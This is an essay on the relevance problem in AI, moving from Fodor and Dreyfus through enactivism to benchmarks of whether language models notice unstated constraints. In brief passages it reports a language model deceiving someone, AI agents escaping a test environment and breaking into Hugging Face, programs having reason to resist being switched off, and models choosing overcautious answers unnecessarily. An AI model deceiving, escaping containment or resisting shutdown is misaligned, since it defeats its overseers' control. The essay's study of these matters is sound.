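In *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance*, the philosopher Richard Samuels (2010) distinguishes several objections to classical computationalism that are often raised together. He argues that some are worrying only if people have implausibly great powers. For instance, a computer that never consults all its beliefs compares badly with people only if people consult all of theirs. Other objections depend on an implausible view of what classical computationalism is committed to, and Fodor's argument about the wind looks like one of these. The rest are hard research questions that any theory of thinking has to answer, including theories that deny thinking is computation.

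Samuels reports in a later survey, *Classical computational models* (Samuels, 2018), that researchers in the classical tradition are fairly calm about objections concerning consciousness and creativity, but that relevance is "of genuine concern" to them because it affects reasoning, planning and learning.

Part of the trouble is that Fodor kept widening the question. He described the frame problem as "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", but also as the whole problem of nondemonstrative inference, or reasoning from evidence that supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Nobody has a complete theory of such reasoning, for people or machines. Sperber and Wilson, who study how people work out what a speaker means, conclude in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996) that Fodor's concerns are worth addressing but that he framed them wrongly.

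### Rules for applying rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, thought that the trouble lay in relying on rules. His argument also begins with the fact that relevance depends on context:

1. What is relevant depends on the context, as it did for the robot that took out a cup either to make tea or to clean the cupboard.
2. So a program that works by rules needs a rule for recognising which context it is in.
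3. Such a rule has to mention features of the situation, such as a kettle that is switched on. But which features count depends on a broader context, since someone may have switched on the kettle to descale it.
4. So the program needs a further rule for recognising the broader context, and that rule meets the same difficulty.
5. The rules never come to an end, and the program never gets as far as the cup.

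A programmer might hope that the series of contexts ends with one so broad that it never changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard reply is that this has worked only in narrow domains such as chess, where the designer knows in advance everything that could be relevant.

Dreyfus thought that people mostly recognise a context without using rules, and so don't face an endless series of them. By 2008 he favoured an account based on the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, in which experience gives the brain a set of attractors. An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points without using rules, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. In the same way, someone who has made a lot of tea reaches for the pot without first classifying the kitchen.

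This answers the argument for people, and it seems to answer it for some machines too, because a trained neural network also has learned dispositions. Its instructions are to multiply and add numbers, and they don't have to be interpreted before they apply. They include nothing about kettles, so the network's response to a kettle depends on the numbers that training has left in it. It can respond differently when there is vinegar on the counter without having a rule about vinegar. Dreyfus's argument therefore counts against programs whose designers try to write down what is relevant in each context, but it doesn't show that a computer can't have the kind of learned response he credited to people.

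A defender of Dreyfus could fall back on Dreyfus's complaint about Rodney Brooks's early mobile robots, which had no central model of the world. He said that they responded to "fixed isolable features of the environment" and not to changes in what those features meant. The same might be true of a network trained only on familiar situations. Michael Wheeler, who shares much of Dreyfus's outlook, treats moving from one context to another as a separate and harder problem.

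Dreyfus thought that people can handle a new context because their familiarity with how things behave lets them step back and work out what is relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he doesn't explain how they do this. New contexts may well be hard for machines, but people's unexplained ability to handle them is weak evidence that machines can't.

### A world that nobody can list

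Jaeger and colleagues go further than Fodor or Dreyfus, since their target is every possible algorithm, including neural networks that learn. They borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, someone has already defined everything that can happen, as in a board game. In a large world, nobody has, and the clues are scarce and sometimes misleading. They hold that living things inhabit a large world and algorithms a small one. Their argument has these steps:

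1. Nobody can list in advance all the features of a large world that might become relevant. The features may be endless, because there is no limit to the ways of dividing up even a small part of the world.
2. Nobody can replace the list with a definition either, because relevant features share no general property across all situations.
3. One might treat the search for relevant features as an optimisation problem, with a space of possibilities and a measure of success. But someone has to choose the space, and if that choice is also an optimisation problem, it needs a space of its own, and so on without end.
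4. An algorithm always works inside a frame that someone else has supplied. Giving it several frames and rules for choosing between them only gives it one larger frame.
5. So no algorithm can fully capture the process of finding what is relevant. Living things do find what is relevant, so what they do is not, at bottom, an algorithm.

According to Jaeger and colleagues, this argument also applies to heuristics. A chess player's rule of thumb works because the player already knows that the situation is a chess game, what counts as winning and which moves are available. A heuristic makes a problem space quicker to search, but it is no use until someone has a problem space.

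No critic seems to have published a reply devoted to this paper, but many of the replies to Fodor and Dreyfus apply to it. The claim about lists is true, but a system can deal with things that nobody has listed. For example, a program can translate a new English sentence even though nobody has listed every English sentence. Its designers did fix the set of characters it accepts, which is a sort of frame, but one wide enough for anything people can write. People have fixed equipment too, since the human eye responds only to certain wavelengths of light.

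The lack of a definition of relevance is not an obstacle either. No single property sets unwanted emails apart from other emails, but filters still catch most of them because they can be trained on examples without a definition. The makers of a filter do have to decide that it should look for unwanted emails. Jaeger and colleagues would say that the people who make this decision are the ones recognising what is relevant.

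The argument that each search space needs another one resembles Dreyfus's argument about rules and has the same weakness. A series of choices can end in something that nobody chose as the solution to a further problem. Jaeger and colleagues say that, for living things, the series ends in evolution. Their simplest example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar by changing how often it turns. They stress that the bacterium intends nothing, has hardly any flexibility and owes its habit to trial and error over countless generations, but they hold that it realises relevance just as a person does when weighing up options.

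The example is a problem for their conclusion. A programmer could write the bacterium's rule in a few lines: turn less often while the sugar is increasing, and more often while it is decreasing. If such a fixed habit is enough for realising relevance, then neither a fixed frame nor an origin in trial and error, which training also provides, rules it out. The bacterium must therefore differ from the program in some other way. Jaeger and colleagues say the difference is that the bacterium builds and maintains itself and can die, so that sugar is good *for it*. That is a claim about what can have goals, and someone could accept it and still think an algorithm can compute everything about relevance.

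### The comparison with Gödel

Jaeger and colleagues also compare their conclusion with a result in mathematics. In the early twentieth century, David Hilbert hoped to put all of mathematics into one formal system, with axioms and mechanical rules of proof. Kurt Gödel proved that this was impossible, because any consistent system of that kind that is strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. Jaeger and colleagues ask why we should expect anyone to formalise the world if nobody can completely formalise even mathematics.

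The comparison with Gödel's theorems is suggestive, but it isn't a proof, because the theorems are about proving statements of arithmetic, not recognising what is relevant. It also supports a weaker conclusion than Jaeger and colleagues need. Gödel's result allows a machine to prove any number of theorems, including every one a particular mathematician will ever need. By analogy, a machine could pick out the relevant facts in any number of situations and still miss them in some.

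Other writers had already used Gödel to argue that minds are not computers, on the grounds that people can see the truth of statements that a given formal system can't prove. Samuels replies in his survey that this argument relies on doubtful assumptions, such as that people can always tell whether a formal theory is consistent. Even if the argument worked, he adds, it would show only that some human abilities go beyond computation. Jaeger and colleagues do not claim that people have these mathematical powers, so only his second objection applies to them.

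### From "no complete theory" to "no machine"

If Jaeger and colleagues are right that no complete formal theory of relevance is possible, it follows at most that every machine will miss something relevant in some situation. To show that machines can't do what people do, they would need the much stronger claim that every machine must fail in certain ordinary situations that people handle. Their argument about lists, definitions and search spaces doesn't support that claim.

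A doctor looking at a rash has no complete theory of relevance either, and she occasionally misses the cause. Jaeger and colleagues say that any limited being faces this obstacle, so it applies to her too. They would answer that a machine can only work by formalising the world, and that the doctor doesn't work that way. But a program can be a formal object without being a formal theory of everything it deals with. A face recognition program, for example, contains no complete theory of faces.

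They also allow that algorithms can "superficially mimic or emulate" the process. How much this concedes depends on what one wants from the imitation. A simulated pocket calculator gives correct answers to sums, although a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Similarly, if a program detects that the cheapest fare requires a railcard and that the traveller has none, she gets a valid ticket even if the program is only imitating the process. The imitation might still fall short if the question is whether the railcard matters to the program.

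A footnote in the paper narrows the claim further. The biologist Robert Rosen had argued that life is not computable, describing an organism as a network of processes that produce one another. Other researchers later simulated his network in the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express anything a computer can compute. Jaeger and colleagues accept the simulation, but say the issue is whether one can fully formalise a living thing, which physically makes its own parts, and not whether one can compute its behaviour. This position is coherent, but it is in tension with their statement that building algorithmic systems that think and act like people is "a pipe dream", since acting is behaviour.

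### What would count against the claim?

Recent work on AI shows how hard it is to test the argument. Theologitis and colleagues cite the 2024 paper for one of the principles behind R3CON, that relevance emerges through continued interaction with the material. Yet R3CON is itself a program, and it outperformed the systems it was compared with. The commercial models that did well in Oka's city-guide test got part of their score by selecting the relevant facts and adapting when the facts changed.

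Jaeger and colleagues can reconcile both results with their claim that algorithms can't identify or solve problems that their rules do not already contain, "explicitly or implicitly". Whenever a program picks out a fact that nobody told it to look for, they can say that its training contained the answer implicitly. When R3CON chooses to arrange Dracula's victims by place and cause of death, they can say that the choice belongs to a larger frame that its designers supplied. If these replies are allowed, no program's behaviour could count against the claim, so it gives us no reason to expect any particular failure.

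A testable version of Jaeger and colleagues' claim would have to name the failures beforehand. For example, researchers could collect situations that arose only after a program's training ended, such as a newly invented game or a fault in a new kind of machine, and keep those in which most people, given the same information, notice the fact that matters. Jaeger and colleagues could then predict that programs will stay well behind people on these cases, however much training the programs receive. They would also have to agree not to explain a success afterwards by saying that the training implicitly contained it.

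If programs caught up, the claim that algorithms can't pick out what is relevant would be false about their behaviour, although it might still be true that nothing is relevant to a program for its own sake. If the gap stayed the same while programs improved at almost everything else, Jaeger and colleagues would have evidence for a limit. They would still have to show that the limit came from the nature of algorithms, since programs might lack something more ordinary, such as the years people spend handling objects and watching what happens.

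## Must a system have something at stake for anything to matter to it?

If Jaeger and colleagues are right, sugar is good for a bacterium, but nothing is good or bad for a program that copies the bacterium's behaviour. Enactivists have the most developed explanation of how anything could be good for a creature without thoughts or feelings.

### How a cell comes to need things

Enzymes in a cell speed up the reactions that make its large molecules, including new enzymes to replace the ones that wear out. The reactions also build the membrane, which keeps the enzymes together in conditions where they can work. Each part exists only because the others are working. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but Jaeger and colleagues don't count it as alive because it doesn't make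 its own parts.

A cell's existence is also precarious. A computer can start again after a year switched off in a cupboard, but a cell that stops taking in matter and energy soon falls apart and cannot be restarted.

Because a cell can fail in this way, it has its own standard of good and bad. Things are good for the cell if they keep its self-production going and bad if they stop it. Jaeger and colleagues regard staying alive as the most basic intrinsic goal, meaning one that arises from a system's own organisation and is not set from outside.

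Survival alone is a crude standard because, as Barrett points out, if norms only rule out death, every state in which the organism stays alive is as good as any other. A hungry cell would be doing as well as a well-fed one until it died. Thompson (2011) therefore says that self-production is not enough. Following Ezequiel Di Paolo, he adds adaptivity, the ability to register that conditions are getting better or worse and to adjust in time. Adaptivity gives a bacterium a reason to prefer more sugar to less, but it's harder to see how it would explain human interests such as learning the violin.

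Enactivists use the term sense-making for the way a living thing responds to its surroundings in light of its needs. Glucose has no special significance until something can live on it. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami quote a description of glucose as an "object worth pursuing" for a bacterium, and they deny that this meaning reduces to the chemistry of glucose.

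An organism's needs and abilities determine what sort of world it lives in. Jaeger and colleagues compare a porpoise with a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs. Both live in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. The porpoise hardly notices the stickiness but has to deal with the flow of water around its body.

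This is a plausible account of how a standard of good and bad could arise without a designer, but it doesn't rule out other ways.

### Strategies in competition

An organism's needs don't by themselves determine what it does next. A bacterium may find sugar, which attracts it, in the same patch of water as a toxin, which repels it. Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization, which he and two colleagues set out in 2012 with human thinking in mind, is about how agents settle such conflicts.

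Vervaeke describes a process instead of trying to define relevance. In this process, which he calls opponent processing, an agent runs opposing strategies against each other and keeps adjusting the balance between them. The doctor looking at a rash, for example, can keep asking about washing powder or move on to medicines, food and pets. If she sticks with washing powder for too long, she may miss the cause, but if she keeps changing the subject, she'll never follow anything up. No fixed ratio is right for every patient, so she has to shift the balance as the answers come in.

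The doctor's choice is a trade-off between exploiting a promising line of questioning and exploring others. Vervaeke describes similar trade-offs between focusing and diversifying, and between general and specialised methods. He groups them all under a broader trade-off between efficiency and resilience. Three standard questions are enough to diagnose most rashes quickly, but a doctor who asks nothing else will miss a rare disease.

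A system does not have to be alive to do this balancing. Reinforcement learning agents also have to trade exploration against exploitation, and Theologitis and colleagues based a software system, R3CON, on Vervaeke's theory. In a 2024 paper, Vervaeke, Jaeger and others criticise the earlier account for treating the allocation of relevance as an algorithm and taking the agent's goals for granted. They use self-production to explain where the goals come from. So one could accept Vervaeke's description of how agents find what is relevant and still reject the claim that only living things can do it.

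Vervaeke also holds that relevance is "transjective", meaning that it is a relation between an agent and its world, rather than a property of the world alone or a matter of opinion. An open door is an opportunity for someone who wants to get through it. This also seems true of machines. A staircase is an obstacle to a robot on wheels but not to a robot with legs, whatever anyone thinks about it. An enactivist can accept this and still say that the staircase doesn't matter to the wheeled robot, since the robot loses nothing if it never gets upstairs.

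### Computers that don't give a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland reached a similar conclusion by thinking about language. His 1979 essay, which Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* summarises for students, tells of a friend who kept a white rat. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that she might have crushed it by moving. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans and pulled it out, and the passers-by applauded.

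Haugeland summed up the trouble with computers by saying that they "don't give a damn". A translator putting a passage with the word "sheepish" into German, for example, has to choose between words that suggest someone simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that only a reader who appreciates the embarrassment in the passage can choose correctly, and that embarrassment makes sense only to a being with a sense of self that can be "awkwardly compromised".

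In 1979 this was a claim about what computers would be able to do. Haugeland's test of understanding was whether a candidate could use a text to answer the questions that competent people could answer from it. Language models now do well on that test with stories like this one. They can pick the bashful word and explain why the passers-by clapped, though nobody has shown that they have a self that can be embarrassed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) had already argued that a system could simulate such feelings without having them, and that Haugeland hadn't shown that it must simulate them to understand them.

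Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies the essay to language models and reaches a different verdict. He reads it through the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, and argues that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible, rather than being extras one could add to a system that already processed language well. If that is right, even a perfect translation wouldn't show understanding. But defending the claim this way gives up the prediction that made it testable.

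Haugeland later put more weight on responsibility. In 2006 he told Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, that science depends on people who care whether theory and observation agree. When the two conflict, these people usually try to remove the conflict, but occasionally they have to consider giving up the whole framework. He also said that a person can refuse to follow a rule, while a computer can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority.

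Haugeland's remarks about John Searle in the same interview suggest a reply. Searle imagined himself following rules for manipulating Chinese sentences without understanding any Chinese, and concluded that no computer understands language by following rules. Haugeland answered that nobody had expected the processor to understand Chinese; they had hoped the whole system would. Similarly, a processor can't refuse an instruction, but a brain cell can't decide not to fire either, and the whole system may still be able to refuse a request because it is wrong. Haugeland considered the idea that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is just following a higher-priority rule. He called it "absurd, and even vile", but gave little argument against it.

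In *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith makes a related distinction between reckoning, the calculation that computers excel at, and judgment. He defines judgment as deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. He expects reckoning systems to change the world, but sees nothing in current AI that approaches judgment.

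For Smith, a system with judgment knows that its representations are about a world and defers to that world when the two disagree. Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a review of his book on the subject, quotes an example in which someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A. Just before the computer copies the file, a trickster swaps the stick for another, so the file goes to the wrong one. Smith objects that the computer can't tell "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick that was there.

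A person who was looking the other way would make the same mistake. The difference would show when she found out about the swap. She would see that the copying had gone wrong, although every step had followed the instruction, and she would look for her own stick. An AI agent might do the same, and one could test whether it does. Smith asks for more, since judgment as he describes it also involves wisdom and even virtue. Drossbucket complains that it's hard to tell where Smith is describing a specific mechanism and where he is leaving room for a future theory.

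### Do evolved goals count as one's own?

Animals got their goals from evolution, much as machines get theirs from engineers, so an enactivist can't call hunger the animal's own because of where it came from. The enactivist could instead argue that hunger belongs to the animal because of what it does now, which is to maintain the body that produces it. A cleaning robot's reward does nothing to maintain the robot. This is a real difference, but many living things have goals that don't maintain them. A Pacific salmon stops eating, swims up a river, spawns and dies. Getting up the river surely matters to the salmon as much as anything does, even though the journey kills it.

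In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry gives an account that fits the salmon better, tracing interests to natural selection. He argues that genes have interests because their spread depends on what the animals carrying them do. This holds even for a moth that doesn't know its markings deceive other animals. The salmon's journey makes sense because the salmon leaves offspring.

Boudry concludes that current AI systems have "goals" only in a thin sense. He argues that when a language model deceives someone, its future spread does not depend on whether the deception works. He allows that programs that copied themselves in the wild might acquire drives of their own after millions of rounds of selection. An enactivist who requires self-production would still ask whether those programs made their own parts. On both accounts, today's models have nothing at stake, but the accounts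 differ on which future machines would.

Readers of Boudry's article objected that the lack of such drives may matter less than he thinks. One cited the incident in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A system can evidently pursue an aim over many steps, and do damage, whether or not anything is at stake for it.

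Functionalism, a widely held view in the philosophy of mind, gives a more basic reply. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects, so the same state could in principle occur in flesh or silicon. On this view, something matters to a system if it plays the right causal role in that system. For example, the system might track it, give up other things to protect it and keep protecting it in new circumstances.

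Functionalists need to describe a role that isn't too easy to fill. A thermostat tracks the temperature and acts to restore it, yet few people think the temperature matters to the thermostat. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low comes closer, because it acts to keep itself running. Enactivists would point out that if it doesn't reach the dock, it only stops, and its owner can recharge it a month later, whereas an animal that runs out of energy dies. A functionalist has to decide whether that difference belongs in the role. If it does, engineers could try to build machines with the same vulnerability.

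### A network that depends on what it recognises

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried to build a small system with something at stake. Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps a body's internal states, such as its temperature, within the range it can survive. They argue that earlier "homeostatic" systems were only instructed to keep some arbitrary number within limits, and that failing to do so had no effect on how those systems worked. They wanted a network whose ability to learn depended on the things it was learning to recognise.

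Their network classifies images of handwritten digits. It learns by correcting itself after each image, and the size of the correction depends on a number called the learning rate. If the rate is too low, the network can't keep up with changes, and if it is too high, learning becomes erratic. Man and colleagues gave the digits power over this number. The digits 5 to 9 raise it, and the digits 0 to 4 lower it. The network can accept or reject the effect:

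1. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network classifies the current digit and works out from its own answer whether the digit would raise or lower the learning rate.
2. It simulates training itself on the images it has seen recently, once at the changed rate and once at the present rate, and compares the accuracy.
3. If the changed rate does better, the network "ingests" the digit and its learning rate changes. Otherwise it leaves the digit alone.

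The researchers then repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels. After one swap, pictures of a 0 carried the label "nine" and pictures of a 9 carried the label "zero", so their effects on the learning rate swapped too. The network had to unlearn the old labels. Man and colleagues compared it with a network with a fixed learning rate and another whose rate drifted at random, and ran each 20 times.

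With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate, and the homeostatic network stayed only slightly behind it up to about 10 swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network also did best on average when periods of few and many swaps alternated, although it raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became frequent and was slow to lower it afterwards. The random network did badly, so merely varying the learning rate didn't help.

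The published pseudocode suggests that the network built by Man and colleagues has rather little at stake, although they say it has "skin in the game". A digit always has the effect that the network predicted, even when the network has misread it. Man and colleagues compare the network to someone who must tell coffee from beer and also needs a drink now and then. A person who mistakes beer for coffee still gets the alcohol, but under the pseudocode the beer would affect him as coffee does.

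The comparison also leaves out a control network that tries higher and lower learning rates in the same way, but without needing a suitable digit to come along first. Including it would help to show whether vulnerability contributed to the results. It might do just as well, or better, because it could adjust its learning rate at any time. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two sets of simple images and didn't compare their method with the standard ones for adjusting learning rates.

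The experiment does show that engineers can make a program's functioning depend on what it recognises. They could go further and build, for instance, a robot that has to find and fit its own spare parts and breaks down for good if it chooses the wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably say that even this robot does not make itself. But in that case being at risk isn't what counts, since the robot would be as mortal as a cell, and they would need to explain what making one's own parts adds.

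### Noticing what matters to someone else

Jaeger and colleagues think that without stakes an agent can't recognise relevance at all, and that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. A fact is relevant only in relation to a goal.
2. An algorithm has no intrinsic goals, only goals that people have given it.
3. So nothing is relevant to the algorithm for its own sake.
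4. So the algorithm can't recognise what is relevant.

The last step doesn't follow. A vet who hears that a sick dog has been in the larder will ask about chocolate at once because it is poisonous to dogs, even though it has no bearing on her own survival. Lawyers, translators and travel agents also routinely notice what is relevant to other people's goals. Step 3 only rules out a fact being relevant to the algorithm's own good, and the woman with no railcard just needs the program to recognise that the fact is relevant to hers.

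A defender could reply that the vet has stakes of her own. She knows what it is to be ill, she cares about the dog or at least her reputation, and she may have learned to recognise other creatures' needs by having needs herself. This is plausible for vets, but it turns the argument into a claim about how one acquires the skill, and there may be more than one way. Language models learn from the writing of people who have been ill, embarrassed and afraid. Perhaps the skill does depend on someone having stakes, and it is enough that the writers had them.

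Having something at stake is not enough to make a system good at recognising relevance. Jaeger and colleagues mention that outside the laboratory there isn't always plenty of food at the top of a sugar gradient, so a bacterium can follow the gradient and go hungry. People's lives depended on clean drinking water, yet for most of history they failed to notice that contaminated water was making them ill. Having something to lose makes mistakes harmful and may push a creature to keep looking, but it doesn't show it where to look.

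### Which behaviour would tell the two sides apart?

Some writers in this tradition make testable claims. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), another reading of AI through Heidegger, argues that systems without care cannot recognise category errors, challenge their own goals or question whether optimising is appropriate. A category error treats something as the wrong kind of thing, such as a request to sort the days of the week by weight. If a program regularly points out that days have no weight, then either it has care or recognising category errors doesn't require it. Challenging a goal is harder to use as a test, because training could also have taught the program to do that.

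Initiative and self-protection are also ambiguous signs of whether anything matters to a system. Boudry says that language models sit there impassively when nobody is asking them anything, but a model will set itself tasks all night if a harness keeps prompting it, so a lack of initiative is not a clear sign that nothing matters to it. Self-protection is ambiguous because any program with a job to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off before it is done, even if it would lose nothing by being switched off afterwards.

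A controlled comparison would be more informative. Researchers could build two systems with the same training data and computing power, but let mistakes damage only one of them. They could then put both in unfamiliar situations and count how often each noticed the fact that mattered to a person it was helping. Enactivists should expect the vulnerable system to do better. So should Cannon, who thinks, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, that AI would have to be more like us to share our sense of relevance. If the vulnerable system did no better, however severe the damage or long the training, they would have little reason to say that noticing what matters to others depends on having something to lose.

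No result of this kind would settle whether anything matters to either system. If the invulnerable system behaved in every way as though its task mattered to it, a functionalist would have reason to say that the task did matter, provided the right processes produced the behaviour. An enactivist would say that it didn't, because of how the system was made and maintained.

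## Do language models notice what a problem leaves unsaid?

Even if nothing matters to a language model, researchers can test whether it notices what matters to the person using it. One such test spread across social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the Mastodon user who posted the question had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

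The question tests relevance because it mentions only the distance, which usually settles whether to walk. Here the distance hardly matters, and the solver has to supply the fact that does by thinking about the goal. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study many questions with a hidden constraint, an unstated requirement that decides which answer is correct. Their other examples include a nearby pharmacy that can't fill the prescription and a cheap copy shop that can't certify a document.

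Earlier researchers had mostly studied the effect of adding irrelevant details. For instance, Shi and colleagues reported in 2023 that an extra sentence in an arithmetic problem easily distracted language models. A model can solve such a problem by ignoring the sentence, because the rest of the text contains everything it needs. In the car wash question, the model must ignore the distance and also recognise something the text doesn't mention, that the car has to be at the car wash.

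The city-guide test that Oka ran in 2025 was easier in another way. Besides supplying the facts, the prompt asked outright which of them affected the route, whereas nothing in the car wash question leads a model to think about relevance. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 points out of 60, the other three commercial models between 41 and 47, and the small open models 28 or less. The test used a single scenario, and GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own.

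### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* put the question to each model through Opper, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, 11 of the 53 answered correctly in a single run, and only five did so ten times out of ten. GPT-5 failed three times in ten.

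Wunderlich writes that any human instinctively knows the answer, but according to the summary, only 71.5% of 10,000 people chose to drive. Some of the others were probably hurrying through the survey. Still, the short distance evidently misleads people as well as models.

The original wording is now a poor test because so many people have written about it. In another of Opper's tests, the model Sonar Pro chose to drive and cited articles about the car wash test to support its answer.

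### Why a correct answer can mislead

Even without this contamination, a correct answer is ambiguous. Li and colleagues point out that a model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, or because the model defaults to driving as the cautious answer to any question of this kind. Removing the constraint distinguishes the two. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, only a model that had taken the car into account will switch to walking.

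Li and colleagues first applied this idea to seven open models, whose output probabilities researchers can inspect. They scored each prompt by taking the natural logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive". A score of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, 2 means "walk" is about seven times as probable as "drive", and −2 means the reverse. They asked about the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same about a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

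In all seven models, the score for the car wash fell as the distance grew, in much the same pattern as the score for the coffee shop. If the need for the car had decided the answer, the car wash score would have stayed below 0 and hardly changed with distance. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. It first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for the coffee shop and 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car made some difference, but a short distance could outweigh it, as though driving there were merely more convenient.

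Six of the models chose to walk to the car wash in all six phrasings of the original question. Across this and two similar questions, about a petrol station and a tyre shop, the six got 9 of 108 prompts right. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose to drive to the car wash every time. But its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, where it scored only 0.9, so the need for the car was enough to make it choose driving. Its score for the car wash still fell with distance, as the other models' scores did, so its correct answers alone don't show that it understood the problem.

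These scores come from answers that models gave without first writing any reasoning, and a model that thinks the question through may do better. Li and colleagues also blanked out or replaced parts of the question, which tests what influenced the answers more directly than inspecting attention weights. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The size of this difference depended so much on the replacement text that they treat the result as only a rough indication.

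### Where models miss the constraint

To find out how widespread the failure is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts and gave them to 14 models, ten times each. They sorted the hidden constraints into five kinds:

- The object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- The proposed means can't do the job, like carrying a sofa on foot.
- Something makes the plan unworkable, like a flat tyre on the car one means to drive.
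- The place doesn't offer the service, like a petrol station that doesn't repair tyres.
- A step or a time window gets in the way, like a shop that has already closed.

The models averaged 84.2% on the prompts where a constraint applied. They averaged between 81.7% and 93.3% on four of the kinds of constraint, but only 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination. GPT-OSS-120B, the model that always chose driving to the car wash, came last overall.

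A more conspicuous distraction made mistakes more likely. Nineteen of the scenarios came in three versions, with distractions of different strengths. In one scenario, a car wash was 50 metres away, a ten-minute walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strongest distraction, 76.1% with the middle one and 84.3% with the weakest.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the scenarios to remove the constraint, as with the gift card, and accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models. This suggested that some of the correct answers to the original scenarios had come from a tendency to choose the cautious option. But the rewritten prompts differed from the originals by about ten words on average, so other changes in wording might have caused the drop.

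### Measuring selectivity

Li and colleagues built the CORE-100 benchmark to settle this question. It consists of 100 scenarios in closely matched versions. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the constraint that the object is too heavy to carry. The versions in each pair differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged every version of each candidate scenario, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the best action and the edit reversed it.

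They then measured selectivity, which is how far a model's choice changes when they remove the constraint:

S = A − R

Selectivity is A − R, where A is the proportion of answers that choose the cautious action when the constraint applies, and R is the proportion that choose it when the constraint doesn't apply. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action 92% of the time with the constraint and 31% without it, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. A model that always drives gets 1 − 1 = 0, although it answers every question with a constraint correctly.

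| | Cautious choice with the constraint (A) | Cautious choice without it (R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

(Li and colleagues calculated selectivity before rounding.)

GPT-5.4 was right 92% of the time when the constraint applied and 69% of the time when it did not, for an average of about 81%. Counting only the questions where the constraint applies would give all ten models higher scores, because all ten applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. It would also change their order. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it ranked fourth by average score because it chose the cautious action unnecessarily in 18% of its answers.

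The human score is generous because the same ratings were used to choose the scenarios. Scenarios on which the raters disagreed were dropped, so those disagreements did not lower the score. Most of the models were still less selective than the raters, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched them.

Scenarios in which an object has to be at the destination were again the hardest. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 73% on these scenarios when the constraint applied and at least 92% on every other kind. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models correctly chose to drive only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 got 47% of the scenarios of this kind right, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got them all right, and two other models got 96%. Li and colleagues note that exposure to the famous question during training may have helped.

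Programming tasks show the same ambiguity. *DevIntent* (2026) tested whether models' code met requirements that the task description had left out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke 42.9% of the requirements that came first among those left out, compared with 5.7% of the stated ones. In one task, all the programs that passed the stated tests failed an unstated requirement to put the output in ascending order, which a human programmer might have missed too. In another task, finding the prime factors of a number, every program met the same requirement, because the standard method produces the factors in ascending order whether or not the model has considered the requirement.

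### Models that notice and go ahead anyway

In all these tests, one of the available actions works. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked at requests where nothing would work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, refuelling an electric car at a petrol station or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 items, each with numbers that invite a calculation. A model passes if it points out that the plan is impossible and doesn't carry on as if it were possible.

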